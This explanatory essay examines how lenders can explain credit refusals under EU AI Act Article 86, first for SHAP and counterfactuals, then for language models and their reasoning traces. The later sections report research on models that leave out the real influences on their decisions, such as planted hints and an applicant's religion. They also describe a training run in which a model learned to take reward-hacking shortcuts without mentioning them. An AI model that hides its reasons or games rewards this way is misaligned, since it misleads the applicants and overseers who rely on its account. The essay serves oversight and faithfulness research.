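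*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* found that DiCE, a program that generates sets of counterfactuals, was little more stable than random explanations. Instability does less harm here because two different counterfactuals can both be true, unlike two different rankings of the main reasons that answer the same question. The lender can check every counterfactual on the network before it sends the letter.

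Some counterfactuals are useless as advice because they require changes nobody can make, such as becoming younger or moving a missed payment three years into the past. Others describe people who could not exist, because the smallest change that changes the network's decision may never occur in real applications. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell compare these counterfactuals to the almost invisible alterations that make an image classifier mistake one object for another. The obvious remedy is to let the search change only what the applicant can change, and only to realistic values.

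Restricting the search to inputs a person can change is useful for giving advice, but it can miss unlawful reasons for a decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell trained a small network to predict law students' grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam results. For some Black students, but no white students, the counterfactual search proposed a different race. No student could follow that advice, but it was evidence that the network treated people differently because of race, and a restricted search would have missed it. They also warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part.

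A lender therefore needs to run two searches, one over all the inputs to find what could have reversed the decision, and one over the inputs the applicant can change, to advise her. Postcode is an awkward case because she could in theory move house, but she needs to know that the lender used it in the decision.

### Rating the methods against Article 86

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten post-hoc methods by how well they could support the explanations the Act requires. SHAP scored highest for Article 86, with 0.80 out of 1. Anchors, which looks for a short if-then rule that reliably leads to the same output, scored 0.68, and RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build a set of rules, scored 0.67.

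The three researchers read Article 86 as requiring an explanation to name only inputs that influenced the output, leave out none that did, stay the same for similar cases, be short and resist manipulation to some extent. They scored each method from 1 to 5 on each property. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the researchers checked them against the literature and changed every one. Nine of the ten methods remained eligible for Article 86. Partial dependence plots did not, because they describe a model's average behaviour and cannot explain one person's refusal.

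The final score is the average of three components. SHAP scored 1.00 for faithfulness, 0.80 for robustness and 0.60 for simplicity, so its final score is 0.80. LIME's final score is 0.40.

The marks summarise what other people have written, not tests run on a network, and some look generous. SHAP got 5 out of 5 for naming only inputs that contribute, but this assumes that the lender calculates the SHAP values exactly, which is rarely possible with 50 inputs. It got 4 out of 5 for stability, although *Beyond single-model XAI* found it highly unstable on a neural network. Lowering only the stability mark to 1, the same as LIME's, reduces SHAP's total to 0.67 and puts Anchors in the lead.

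Sovrano and colleagues found that the ranking changed little when they varied the weight given to each legal requirement, but they did not vary the marks themselves. They also say that the scores only compare these methods with each other and do not prove that any of them complies with the Act. Their criteria leave out one of the four tests for a refusal letter, whether the applicant can use the explanation, and SHAP did worst on that test in the example. A lender that picked SHAP because of the ranking would still have to check the reasons SHAP gives by running the network with changed inputs.

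### Simplicity and error

Better methods may fix some of these faults, but there is a limit that no method can get around. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler model *g* that stands in for the original model *f*. He measures the complexity *K* of each by the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the same outputs, a quantity known as Kolmogorov complexity. The smallest error possible for an explanation of at most *k* bits is then

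ε(*k*) = the minimum of *E*(*f*, *g*) over all *g* with *K*(*g*) ≤ *k*,

where *E* measures how far the outputs of *g* differ from those of *f*. Allowing a longer explanation can reduce this error and never increases it. The error is sure to reach zero only when *k* is as large as *K*(*f*), the complexity of the model itself.

Any explanation that is simpler than the network, meaning that it can be written as a shorter program, must differ from the network's output for at least one possible applicant. If it gave the same output for every applicant, its shortest program would also be a program for the network. The network's shortest program could then be no longer than the explanation's, which contradicts the assumption that the explanation is simpler.

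The theorem guarantees only that the explanation and the network differ on at least one input, and that input might describe an applicant who will never exist. The explanation could still be right about most people, including the one who asked for it. A large number of weights also doesn't prove that a network is complex in this sense, since a short rule might produce the same outputs. Nobody can check this in general, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every case.

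Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. Article 86 requires an account of only one decision, and Rao also shows that explanations of a limited region can be much simpler than explanations of the whole model. His conclusion would be a more serious objection to a law that required a short and perfect account of the whole model.

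Near the applicant who is new in her job, with *d* = 0.6 and *t* = 0.1, the toy network's formula simplifies to "risk is twice the amount by which debt exceeds time in the job". This is exact as long as her debt stays above her time in the job and the two add up to less than 1. For the person with *t* = 0.9, it gives −0.6 instead of −0.5 and is also wrong about how more debt would change her risk. A network with 200 units is made of similar pieces, each with a simple formula, but there can be a great many of them, and the piece around a given applicant may be too small to cover any change she could realistically make. A counterfactual can be exact however complicated the network is, because it reports the network's output for just one other application, but it doesn't show what the output would be for any application in between.

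## Do these methods still work when a language model assesses the applicant?

The credit network in the last few examples took a fixed list of numbers, gave the same score whenever those numbers were the same, and ran on the lender's own computers. None of this has to be true of an LLM. The lender can still change something in the application and run the model again, which is all that SHAP and counterfactuals need. But deciding what to change is harder, and a single run is no longer enough to establish what the result would have been with that change.

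### How lenders use language models

An LLM can score the whole application or do part of the work, such as summarising bank statements or drafting a recommendation for a loan officer. In some systems the LLM is one of several AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in steps and can fetch documents or run other software.

Large European banks seem to have made little use of LLMs for scoring, at least in 2025. Between May and August that year, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the biggest banks in the euro area, held workshops with 13 banks. Ten of them used AI for credit scoring, but none reported using generative AI, the category that includes LLMs, according to *AI workshops with banks 2025* (ECB, 2025). They cited development time, cost and trustworthiness, and preferred systems designed for a particular kind of loan. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report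 in *AI's impact on banking* that most relied on models made of decision trees. They warn against generalising from so few banks, and the workshops did not cover non-bank lenders.

The banks sometimes automated small consumer loans entirely. They also differed on what it means to keep a human in the loop. At some banks it meant only that an employee would explain the decision if the customer asked. An employee who only explains a decision has not taken part in it, so the decision is still solely automated under the GDPR.

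LLMs are more common in other parts of a bank. In his speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (2026), Pedro Machado, a member of the ECB's supervisory board, said that more than 85% of large banks use AI in some form, and that they use generative AI mainly for IT, legal and document analysis, and customer service. A factsheet from the EU's banking authority, the EBA (2025), lists summarising documents and assessing creditworthiness as separate uses. In lending the two can overlap, because a loan officer may read only the summary.

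North American banks have gone further. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) describes an agent that gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications. First Internet Bank of Indiana uses agents for compliance reviews of government-backed small business loans, which now take less than an hour instead of eight to ten, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks also let AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. These examples concern mortgages and business loans. For a consumer loan in the EU, an LLM is probably more likely to prepare the file than to set the score.

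### Words, passages or facts

Attribution methods divide a score among inputs, so the lender has to decide what counts as an input. If it sends the LLM a form with 21 fields, it can treat each field as an input. A file of payslips, bank statements and a covering letter has no such ready-made units.

The smallest possible unit is the token, a piece of text that an LLM processes as one item, often a short word or part of a longer one. TokenSHAP estimates each token's share of the output by sampling combinations of tokens. These shares are of little use to a refused applicant, because her income of "€2,100" may be split into several tokens, and she can't act on the information that "100" lowered her score.

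Whole passages are easier to understand, but a loan file often contains the same fact more than once. Suppose the applicant's payslip shows that she started her job eight months ago, and she also mentions the new job in her covering letter. The LLM scores her file 0.50, and the lender requires 0.65. The lender's software then removes passages and has the LLM rescore the file after each removal.

| What the software removes | Score |
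|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| The start date on the payslip | 0.50 |
| The sentence in the letter | 0.50 |
| Both mentions of the new job | 0.70 |
| The list of her debts | 0.65 |

Removing only one mention of her short time in the job doesn't change the score, because the LLM can still use the other. If her debts always lower the score by 0.15, SHAP gives −0.15 to the debts and −0.10 to each mention of the job, so the debts look like the main reason. If the lender treats both mentions as one input, her short time in the job gets −0.20 and looks like the main reason instead.

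The lender should divide the file by facts, because the applicant can correct or contest them. This takes more work than dividing it by passages, since somebody has to find every place where a fact appears. Even if both mentions of the applicant's start date were removed, the LLM could infer it from the first salary payment on her bank statement.

*Shapley in Context* (2026) tests Shapley values on LLM predictions from financial text. In one case, it uses them to divide a company's total risk among the risk headings. It finds that the values satisfy several rules based on financial expertise, so an analyst can compare the importance of different headings within one model, or of the same heading in two models. The paper also suggests using the values for credit scoring. The method may work less well there if the same fact appears under several headings, as in the example.

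### Changing a file without spoiling it

Removing text can also create a file unlike any real application. A payslip without a start date looks incomplete or altered, and the LLM may lower the score for that reason. The lender would then measure the effect of a missing date rather than the effect of a short time in the job.

Replacing a fact is usually better than deleting it. To test whether the applicant's time in the job mattered, the lender can change "eight months" to "three years" and run the LLM again. But the lender also has to change the payslip, the letter and the bank statements to match, or the file will contradict itself. A form avoids most of this trouble because each fact has its own field.

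The automatic search for counterfactuals described earlier can't be applied directly to text, because it adjusts numbers gradually in the direction that improves the score, and there is no wording halfway between "permanent contract" and "temporary contract". The lender has to write the alternatives itself, or have software generate them, and try them one by one. It can test a reason it already suspects, but it may miss one nobody thought of, such as the tone of the applicant's letter.

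If several agents assess an application, the lender has to rerun the whole chain to test the effect of changing one document. Suppose one agent summarises the documents and another recommends a refusal based on the summary. An attribution for the second agent can show that the phrase "irregular income" mattered, but not which payslip led the first agent to write it. Changing a payslip may also cause an agent to request another document, so the two runs may differ in more than the payslip.

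### When the same application gets different answers

Because software usually picks an LLM's words partly at random, the lender may have to describe a decision in terms of probability. Suppose the LLM recommended refusing the applicant, and the lender runs her unchanged file through it another 100 times. If the LLM recommends refusal 98 times, the lender can reasonably look for the reason in her file. If it recommends refusal 50 times, chance was one of the main elements of the decision, and the lender would have to mention it to explain the decision honestly.

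Counterfactuals need repeated runs too. If the LLM recommends approval with probability *p*, the share of approvals in *n* runs has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which is five percentage points for *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 100. Suppose it approves 40 of 100 runs with the applicant's real file and 50 of 100 after the lender lowers her debts. The standard error of that ten-point difference is about seven points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 400 runs of each version, the standard error falls to 3.5 points and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A change that raises approvals from 2 in 100 to 97 in 100 is clear much sooner, and the lender could put those figures in its letter.

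Randomness also undermines some of SHAP's guarantees. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, point out that the guarantees assume a model that always gives the same output for the same input. They examine which guarantees hold in different versions of the method, and find trade-offs between speed, agreement with exact Shapley values and the guarantees.

Random variation in an LLM's scores can break these methods' guarantees. An input that the model does not use should get a value of zero. But if the LLM happens to score a file 0.50 with the applicant's phone number and 0.54 without it, the phone number appears to have lowered her score. The values may also fail to add up to the right total if the LLM scores the same version of the file differently on two occasions. Storing the first score for each version and reusing it fixes the total, but the phone number still gets a negative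 value.

A lender can make the answer more repeatable by setting the software always to choose the most likely next word, but this does not make it less sensitive to how the lender presents the file. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues warn that the order of the fields or the wording of the prompt can affect an LLM's output. They recommend testing different orders, separators and descriptions, but did not measure the effect.

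Suppose the LLM recommends refusing the applicant when the form lists her debts before her income, and approving her when her income comes first. A refusal letter citing her debts would be misleading, because she would have got the loan with the same debts if the form had listed her income first. The lender should test whether changing the order changes the recommendation before it uses the system, and again for any refusal it has to explain.

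### The cost of an explanation

All these runs cost far more with an LLM than with a small credit network. AlMarri and colleagues used a version of SHAP that samples a few orders and reference cases. The number of times the software has to call the LLM for one applicant is roughly

*T* × (*M* + 1) × *B*,

where *T* is the number of orders, *M* the number of inputs and *B* the number of reference cases. With four orders, 21 inputs and five reference cases, one explanation takes 440 calls. The researchers estimate that another common version of SHAP would need about 2,205.

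If a call costs one cent, the 440 calls for SHAP cost €4.40, which a lender can afford for an applicant who asks for an explanation. With the same settings, a file of 3,000 tokens, each treated as an input, would require about 60,000 calls and cost €600. Testing one alternative value for each of the 21 fields, with 100 runs per field, takes 2,100 calls and costs €21. This is more than the €4.40 for SHAP, but the applicant learns what would have changed the recommendation.

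AlMarri and colleagues consider the number of model calls a problem for audits. They explained 250 cases for each of four LLMs on three datasets, which adds up to about 1.32 million calls. A supervisor looking for discrimination would need many cases too, but it could compare recommendations for matched applicants without calculating SHAP values.

### Rerunning a model the lender does not control

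A lender that runs an LLM on its own servers can keep the exact version that assessed the applicant. Many lenders will instead use a provider's LLM through an API, which lets their software send text to the provider's computers and receive the answer. According to Machado, generative AI often comes from a few large providers, whose models are not fully transparent to the banks that use them.

A lender can't use integrated gradients or DeepLIFT through an API that returns only text, because both need access to the network's internal calculations. It can still use SHAP, LIME and counterfactual tests, but it may have to prompt the LLM to give its score as a number. If the LLM gives only round figures such as 0.6 or 0.7, a change to the input that has a small effect may seem to have none.

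The provider may also update the LLM or withdraw the old version. If the applicant asks in June for an explanation of a January refusal, a test on the June version can't show what the January version would have done. Singh and colleagues found that none of the 13 banks let their AI models continue learning after deployment, because they wanted to keep them stable and auditable. A bank that uses an LLM through an API needs the provider to promise that the model won't change.

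To be able to reproduce a decision, the lender would have to record at least:

- the exact text sent to the LLM, including the instructions and the order of the documents;
- the original documents and any text that software extracted from them;
- the model's name and exact version, and the settings that control randomness;
- the full output, including any score;
- for a system of agents, every message between agents and every result from other software;
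- what the loan officer saw, and whether they changed the recommendation.

The record contains the LLM's input and output. To find out why the LLM produced that output, the lender also needs to run new tests on the same version. Its contract with the provider should therefore keep that version available for as long as applicants can contest a refusal. If the provider won't agree, the lender can run the counterfactual tests soon after each refusal and store the results. The AI Act's general six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for this purpose, since CK's dispute over her phone contract lasted more than five years.

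### Tests on real loan data

Two studies from 2025 applied SHAP to LLMs that assessed loans. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues used about 396,000 loans from the American lending platform LendingClub, issued between 2007 and 2016. They gave 21 facts about each loan in a test set to three open LLMs with seven to nine billion weights, and asked for the probability that the borrower would repay in full. For comparison, they trained LightGBM, a conventional program that combines many decision trees, on the rest of the data.

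LightGBM predicted repayment better than the three LLMs. Given one repaid loan and one defaulted loan chosen at random, it gave the repaid loan the higher score 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 67% for the best LLM, Gemma-2-9B, and 65% and 61% for the other two.

The researchers then calculated SHAP values for 250 loans. The LLMs and LightGBM relied on many of the same facts, such as income and the loan's risk grade, but weighted them differently. Loan length was the third most important input for LightGBM but had almost no effect on the LLMs' estimates. Higher interest rates raised LightGBM's estimate of repayment but lowered the estimates of all three LLMs.

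SHAP may still have worked on the LLMs, since two models can use the same facts differently. The LLMs' treatment of interest rates is the more natural one, because lenders charge riskier borrowers higher rates. LightGBM may already have accounted for that risk through the detailed risk grade. Some of the differences in ranking may also come from overlapping inputs, since the data included both a grade from A to G and a sub-grade, such as A1, that contains the grade.

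The result for debt was more worrying. When prompted, all three LLMs produced the answer that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely. But in Gemma-2-9B's case, high debt ratios appeared to raise the score, based on the SHAP values. A lender that relied on Gemma's answer could tell an applicant that her debts counted against her when they had raised her score.

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues tested such answers more systematically in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*. They used four open LLMs with three to nine billion weights and data on loans, company bankruptcies in Poland and expiring financial licences in Hong Kong. They asked each LLM whether the impact of each numerical input would be positive, negative or neutral, once requesting only the answer and once requesting a brief explanation as well. They compared the answers with the SHAP values for 250 cases. An input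 counted as positive if its SHAP values tended to rise as the input rose, negative if they tended to fall, and neutral if the two had little connection.

| LLM | Matches on loan data, answer only | Matches on loan data, with explanation | Average for all three tasks, answer only | Average for all three tasks, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 50% | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 46% | 47% |
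| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 25% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 29% | 37% |

Guessing among three answers would be right about 33% of the time, so Qwen did worse than chance. Asking for an explanation improved every LLM's average, but not its result on every task. The loan data had only 12 numerical inputs, so a single match changes the score by eight percentage points, and small differences between the LLMs mean little.

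The LLMs' SHAP values also had little in common with LightGBM's. On the loan data, the two agreed on the direction of an input's effect 60% of the time on average, compared with about 50% by chance. Their rankings of the inputs had an average correlation of 0.15, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the LLMs judged an input by words in its name, such as "cash" or "profit", rather than by how they used it. That is plausible, but the wording of the question may be part of the problem. The question was what impact an input would have on the classification task, which an LLM could interpret as a question about finance rather than about its own scoring. In the bankruptcy task, a "positive" impact meant a higher risk of bankruptcy, so an answer of "positive" for cash may have reflected that cash is good for a company.

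Some mismatches may also be due to errors in the SHAP values, because the researchers used only four orders and five reference cases. They acknowledge that other choices could change the values.

The results are weak evidence about the best LLMs of 2026, because the models tested dated from 2024, were small even then, and received no examples of repaid or defaulted loans in the prompt. A larger model might predict repayment better and describe its own behaviour more accurately, or it might only write more convincing answers.

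*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about LLMs that explain a conventional credit model instead of their own scores. Without a list of the inputs that mattered most, an LLM may choose plausible risk factors that do not reflect how the credit model works. The paper advises against using LLMs in place of SHAP.

None of these comparisons tests the explanation a refused applicant would receive. In the three-model study, the LLMs wrote a short explanation for each loan, but the published comparison covers only their answers about inputs in general. A more useful test would be to take one refusal, ask the LLM for its reasons, change each fact it names, and rerun the application to see whether the recommendation changes.

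## Can the language model's own account serve as the explanation?

A lender whose LLM recommends refusing a loan can have the same LLM write the refusal letter. The LLM might write that the applicant has been in her job for only eight months, that debt payments already take up 30% of her income, and that the two together make repayment uncertain. But it could have written an equally plausible letter if her postcode had led to the refusal.

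### Reasons written before and after the recommendation

A self-explanation comes after the recommendation, when the lender asks the LLM for its reasons. By then the refusal is part of the text the LLM is continuing, so the LLM is likely to give respectable reasons whatever produced the refusal. If the lender asks weeks later in a new conversation, the LLM has only the file and the outcome to go on, as any outsider would.

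A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, comes before the recommendation. Many recent LLMs, known as reasoning models, write one by default. Each word of the trace becomes part of the input for the words after it, so the trace can influence the recommendation, unlike a self-explanation written afterwards.

A reasoning trace can influence the answer without being a full account of how the model reached it. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) distinguishes causal faithfulness (the answer depends on the trace) from explanatory faithfulness (the trace reflects how the model decided). Suppose the LLM adds up the applicant's debts in its trace and uses the total, but also counts her postcode against her without mentioning it. The recommendation depends on the trace, but the trace leaves out a reason. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a shortcut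 from the prompt to the answer, which exists because the LLM can still draw on the whole file, not just the trace, when it writes the recommendation.

Parts of a trace may also have no function. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing long after their answer is fixed. Researchers themselves often treat traces as a way to make a model interpretable. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 papers that used reasoning traces and estimated that 244 did so.

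### Planting an influence

To find out whether an LLM's account leaves out real reasons, researchers can plant one. A lender could do the same with a loan file:

1. Run the applicant's file and record the recommendation, in this case approval.
2. Add a note that should not matter, such as "The branch manager expects this one to be refused", and run the file again.
3. Do this for many files, and keep those where the recommendation changes to match the note.
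4. Count how many of the accounts in those cases give the note as a reason.

The share in the last step is the faithfulness rate. Because a recommendation has only two possible values, some will match the note by chance, so the lender should run each version several times. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a training reward for more faithful traces, reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the planted answer by chance.

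Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They compared similar prompts that differed in one biasing feature, according to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. The feature changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention it. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested two reasoning models on multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length does not give a lender a reason to trust a trace.

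*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. It used 498 exam questions and hints that pointed to a wrong answer, in 41,832 runs. In 10,276 cases, a model changed its answer to the one a written hint suggested. Another LLM, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the trace acknowledged relying on the hint. The traces did so in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. For example, two models with 32 billion weights scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

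The type of hint mattered a great deal. The loan equivalents in this table are illustrations, not part of the experiment.

| Hint in the experiment | Loan equivalent | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | The file mentions an earlier refusal | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | A senior manager gives an opinion | 53.9% |
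| Hidden tags contain an answer key | A leftover code marks the file as declined | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | A note states what the internal review expects | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | The file contains data the lender should not have | 79.4% |

The top two rows should worry a lender most, because loan files commonly contain earlier refusals and colleagues' opinions. An applicant would need to know if an earlier refusal had counted against her, especially if that refusal was a mistake.

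### What counts as admitting an influence

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment but 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 traces in three ways to show how much the definition matters. A search for telltale phrases gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%. The rate rose to 82.6% when a panel of three LLMs also judged the traces that the search had missed. It was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

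For hints about a professor's opinion, the combined method gave a faithfulness rate of 97.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 53.9%. Most of the disputed traces mentioned the professor without clearly relying on the opinion. Suppose an LLM writes: "The manager expects a refusal, but the figures should decide. Her debts are high, so refuse." A phrase search counts this trace as faithful because it mentions the manager. But if the LLM would have approved her without the manager's note, the trace is misleading, arguably more so than if it had left the manager out.

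Article 86 calls for the stricter standard, since the applicant needs to know what the decision was based on, not which words appeared before it. Without that standard, a provider could advertise whichever faithfulness rate looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models, at 98.9%, when measured with the combined method, but seventh, at 68.3%, when measured with Claude Sonnet 4. A lender that compares products by their faithfulness rates has to ask how each provider measured them.

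### Unmentioned reasons in loan decisions

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven LLMs on a task closer to lending than exam questions with planted answers. The models approved or rejected 2,500 synthetic loan applications. An LLM read a few of the applications and suggested features that might affect a decision. For each feature, software then generated two versions of an application, one with the feature and one without it.

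If *b* applications win approval only with the feature and *c* only without it, the effect among *N* applications is (*b* − *c*)/*N*. McNemar's test checks whether the imbalance could be due to chance, using the statistic

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

For example, the test statistic equals 4 when *b* = 60 and *c* = 40, just above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Arcuschin and colleagues required stronger evidence because they tested many features. They reported a feature as an unmentioned influence only if the LLM gave it as a reason in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

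Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In its reasoning, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in the first case and as outweighed by good credit in the second, and it did not mention religion. Across the 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 93 decisions. It cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

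Gemma 3 27B also approved 4.4 percentage points more applications when they were written formally, and 4.8 points more when they suggested good English. An applicant could act on these reasons if she were told about them.

The LLMs gave only one response to each version, so a single reversal may be chance, and the evidence comes from the imbalance over thousands of applications. The software may also have changed more than the intended feature, although a quality check removed 42% of the candidate features for problems of this kind. An effect of 3.7 points leaves most decisions unchanged, so an account that omits religion would be right for most applicants and wrong for a few, and no applicant could tell which group they were in.

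### When the provider hides the trace

A lender that uses an LLM through a provider's API may receive the full reasoning trace, a summary of it or only the answer. The provider can change which of these it returns without the lender's agreement. In a forum thread called *Massive Regression*, users complained that Gemini's detailed reasoning had disappeared from AI Studio, Google's tool for developers.

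Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, measured what someone who sees only the answer would miss. In 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint, he searched the trace and the answer separately for words related to the hint.

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the trace and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the trace | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
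| In neither | 11.8% |

The hint appeared in 93% of the traces from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but in none of the 819 answers. These word counts overstate how often the traces contained an admission of relying on the hint. A lender still has a strong reason not to base its letter on the answer alone when a trace is available.

A lender that sees only a summary can't tell whether a missing reason was absent from the trace or left out of the summary. The lender should ask for full traces in its contract and store each one with the other records of the decision. If the provider refuses, the lender can still plant influences and check whether the summaries mention them.

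The full trace would be too long for a letter explaining a decision, because the CJEU expects explanations to be concise. *Lie to Me* reports median trace lengths of 827 to 3,818 tokens for a single exam question, depending on the model. Whoever shortens the trace may leave out the real reason for the decision.

### Training a model to keep quiet

Google's experience suggests that it would be a mistake for a provider to try to improve a lending model by penalising traces that mention a postcode or nationality. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run with a penalty for shortcuts, which are tricks that earn a high score in training without properly doing the task. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

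Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

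This was one small run, and Google didn't use it for any product, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other models. But the same effect is likely in other models, because leaving out a word avoids the penalty and is usually easier to learn than solving the task another way. A lending model trained like this could stop mentioning postcodes but keep using them, and its traces would look better than before. Lenders should therefore ask providers whether they trained on the content of the traces, and be wary of preferring a model just because its reasoning never mentions anything awkward.

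### The case for reading traces anyway

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, thinks people have drawn too pessimistic a conclusion from the hint experiments. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) points out that the planted hints were trivial. A model can take in "the answer is A" without writing anything in its trace. If a clue takes several steps to work out, the model has to use the trace to work it out, and the steps should be visible.

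METR tested this with mathematics problems that the models could not solve and 131 clues of varying difficulty. One clue gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too hard to use without a reasoning trace. METR found three of these runs in which the trace plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. An LLM that saw the problem, trace and answer, but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that did not. Detection stayed at about 99% even for clues so easy that the models often failed to mention them.

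This is good evidence that traces are useful for checking long calculations. If the LLM adds up six months of bank statements to work out what the applicant owes, the trace will probably include the sums, where a clerk can find a misread figure. A lender that discards traces loses its best means of catching such mistakes.

It helps much less with the reasons an applicant is most likely to suspect. An LLM can mark an applicant down for a postcode or an informal letter without any calculation, so these reasons resemble METR's easiest clues. METR's detector could also rely on the difference between working through a hard problem and stating the answer without working it out. That difference is missing in a loan refusal, because an LLM influenced by a postcode can still write sensible paragraphs about debt.

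*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds that some reasoning traces that appear unfaithful are only incomplete. This is a fair defence of a trace that omits a minor factor, and the CJEU does not require an explanation to include every step. But the defence fails if the omitted factor could have changed the result.

### Changing a factor the letter names

Tests with planted influences show what an account leaves out. The lender can check the reasons the account does give with a counterfactual test, changing those details in the file and rerunning the model. If the applicant was refused because she had been in her job for only eight months, changing that to three years should make the model approve her much more often.

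The rerun has to take place in a fresh conversation, because the original file and refusal could otherwise affect the new answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) stresses this point, and finds that the counterfactuals LLMs write about their own decisions are unreliable. The proposed changes tend to be either larger than necessary or too small to change the decision. A loan applicant might be told that she would be approved with ten years in her job and no debts, which is true but useless because it asks for far more than she needs. Or she might be told that nine months in the job would be enough, when she would still be refused.

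*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on judging the tone of texts and the logical relation between sentences. The larger models were much more likely to propose a change to the text that actually reversed their answer. The researchers still recommend checking each model's reliability.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, made the most thorough attempt to measure whether self-explanations are informative. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with a similar case. The observers were five LLMs. Each saw a question and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to a question that differed in one or two facts, once without the model's explanation and once with it. The measure is

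(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, they have removed nine of 30 errors, or 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, including one about people's incomes and one about bank marketing. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors, depending on the model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar test with people as well as LLMs, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

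So a self-explanation contains information about what the model will do, and a lender has good reason to use it. But the improvement is an average, and the applicant needs a correct account of one refusal. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. For instance, GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma in which a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

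An error rate of 6% would be high for a document that people use to plan their finances. The explanations also left two thirds of an observer's errors in place. Random variation in the answers accounts for only some of those remaining errors. For one model, Qwen3-32B, the explanations removed 36% of the errors, while a perfect observer could have removed 78%.

### Teaching a model to explain itself

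Better training might close the gap. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and investigates its cause. An LLM proposes causes, edits the prompt to test each one, and compares 30 responses to the original prompt with 30 to the edited one. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed two parameters, Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30.

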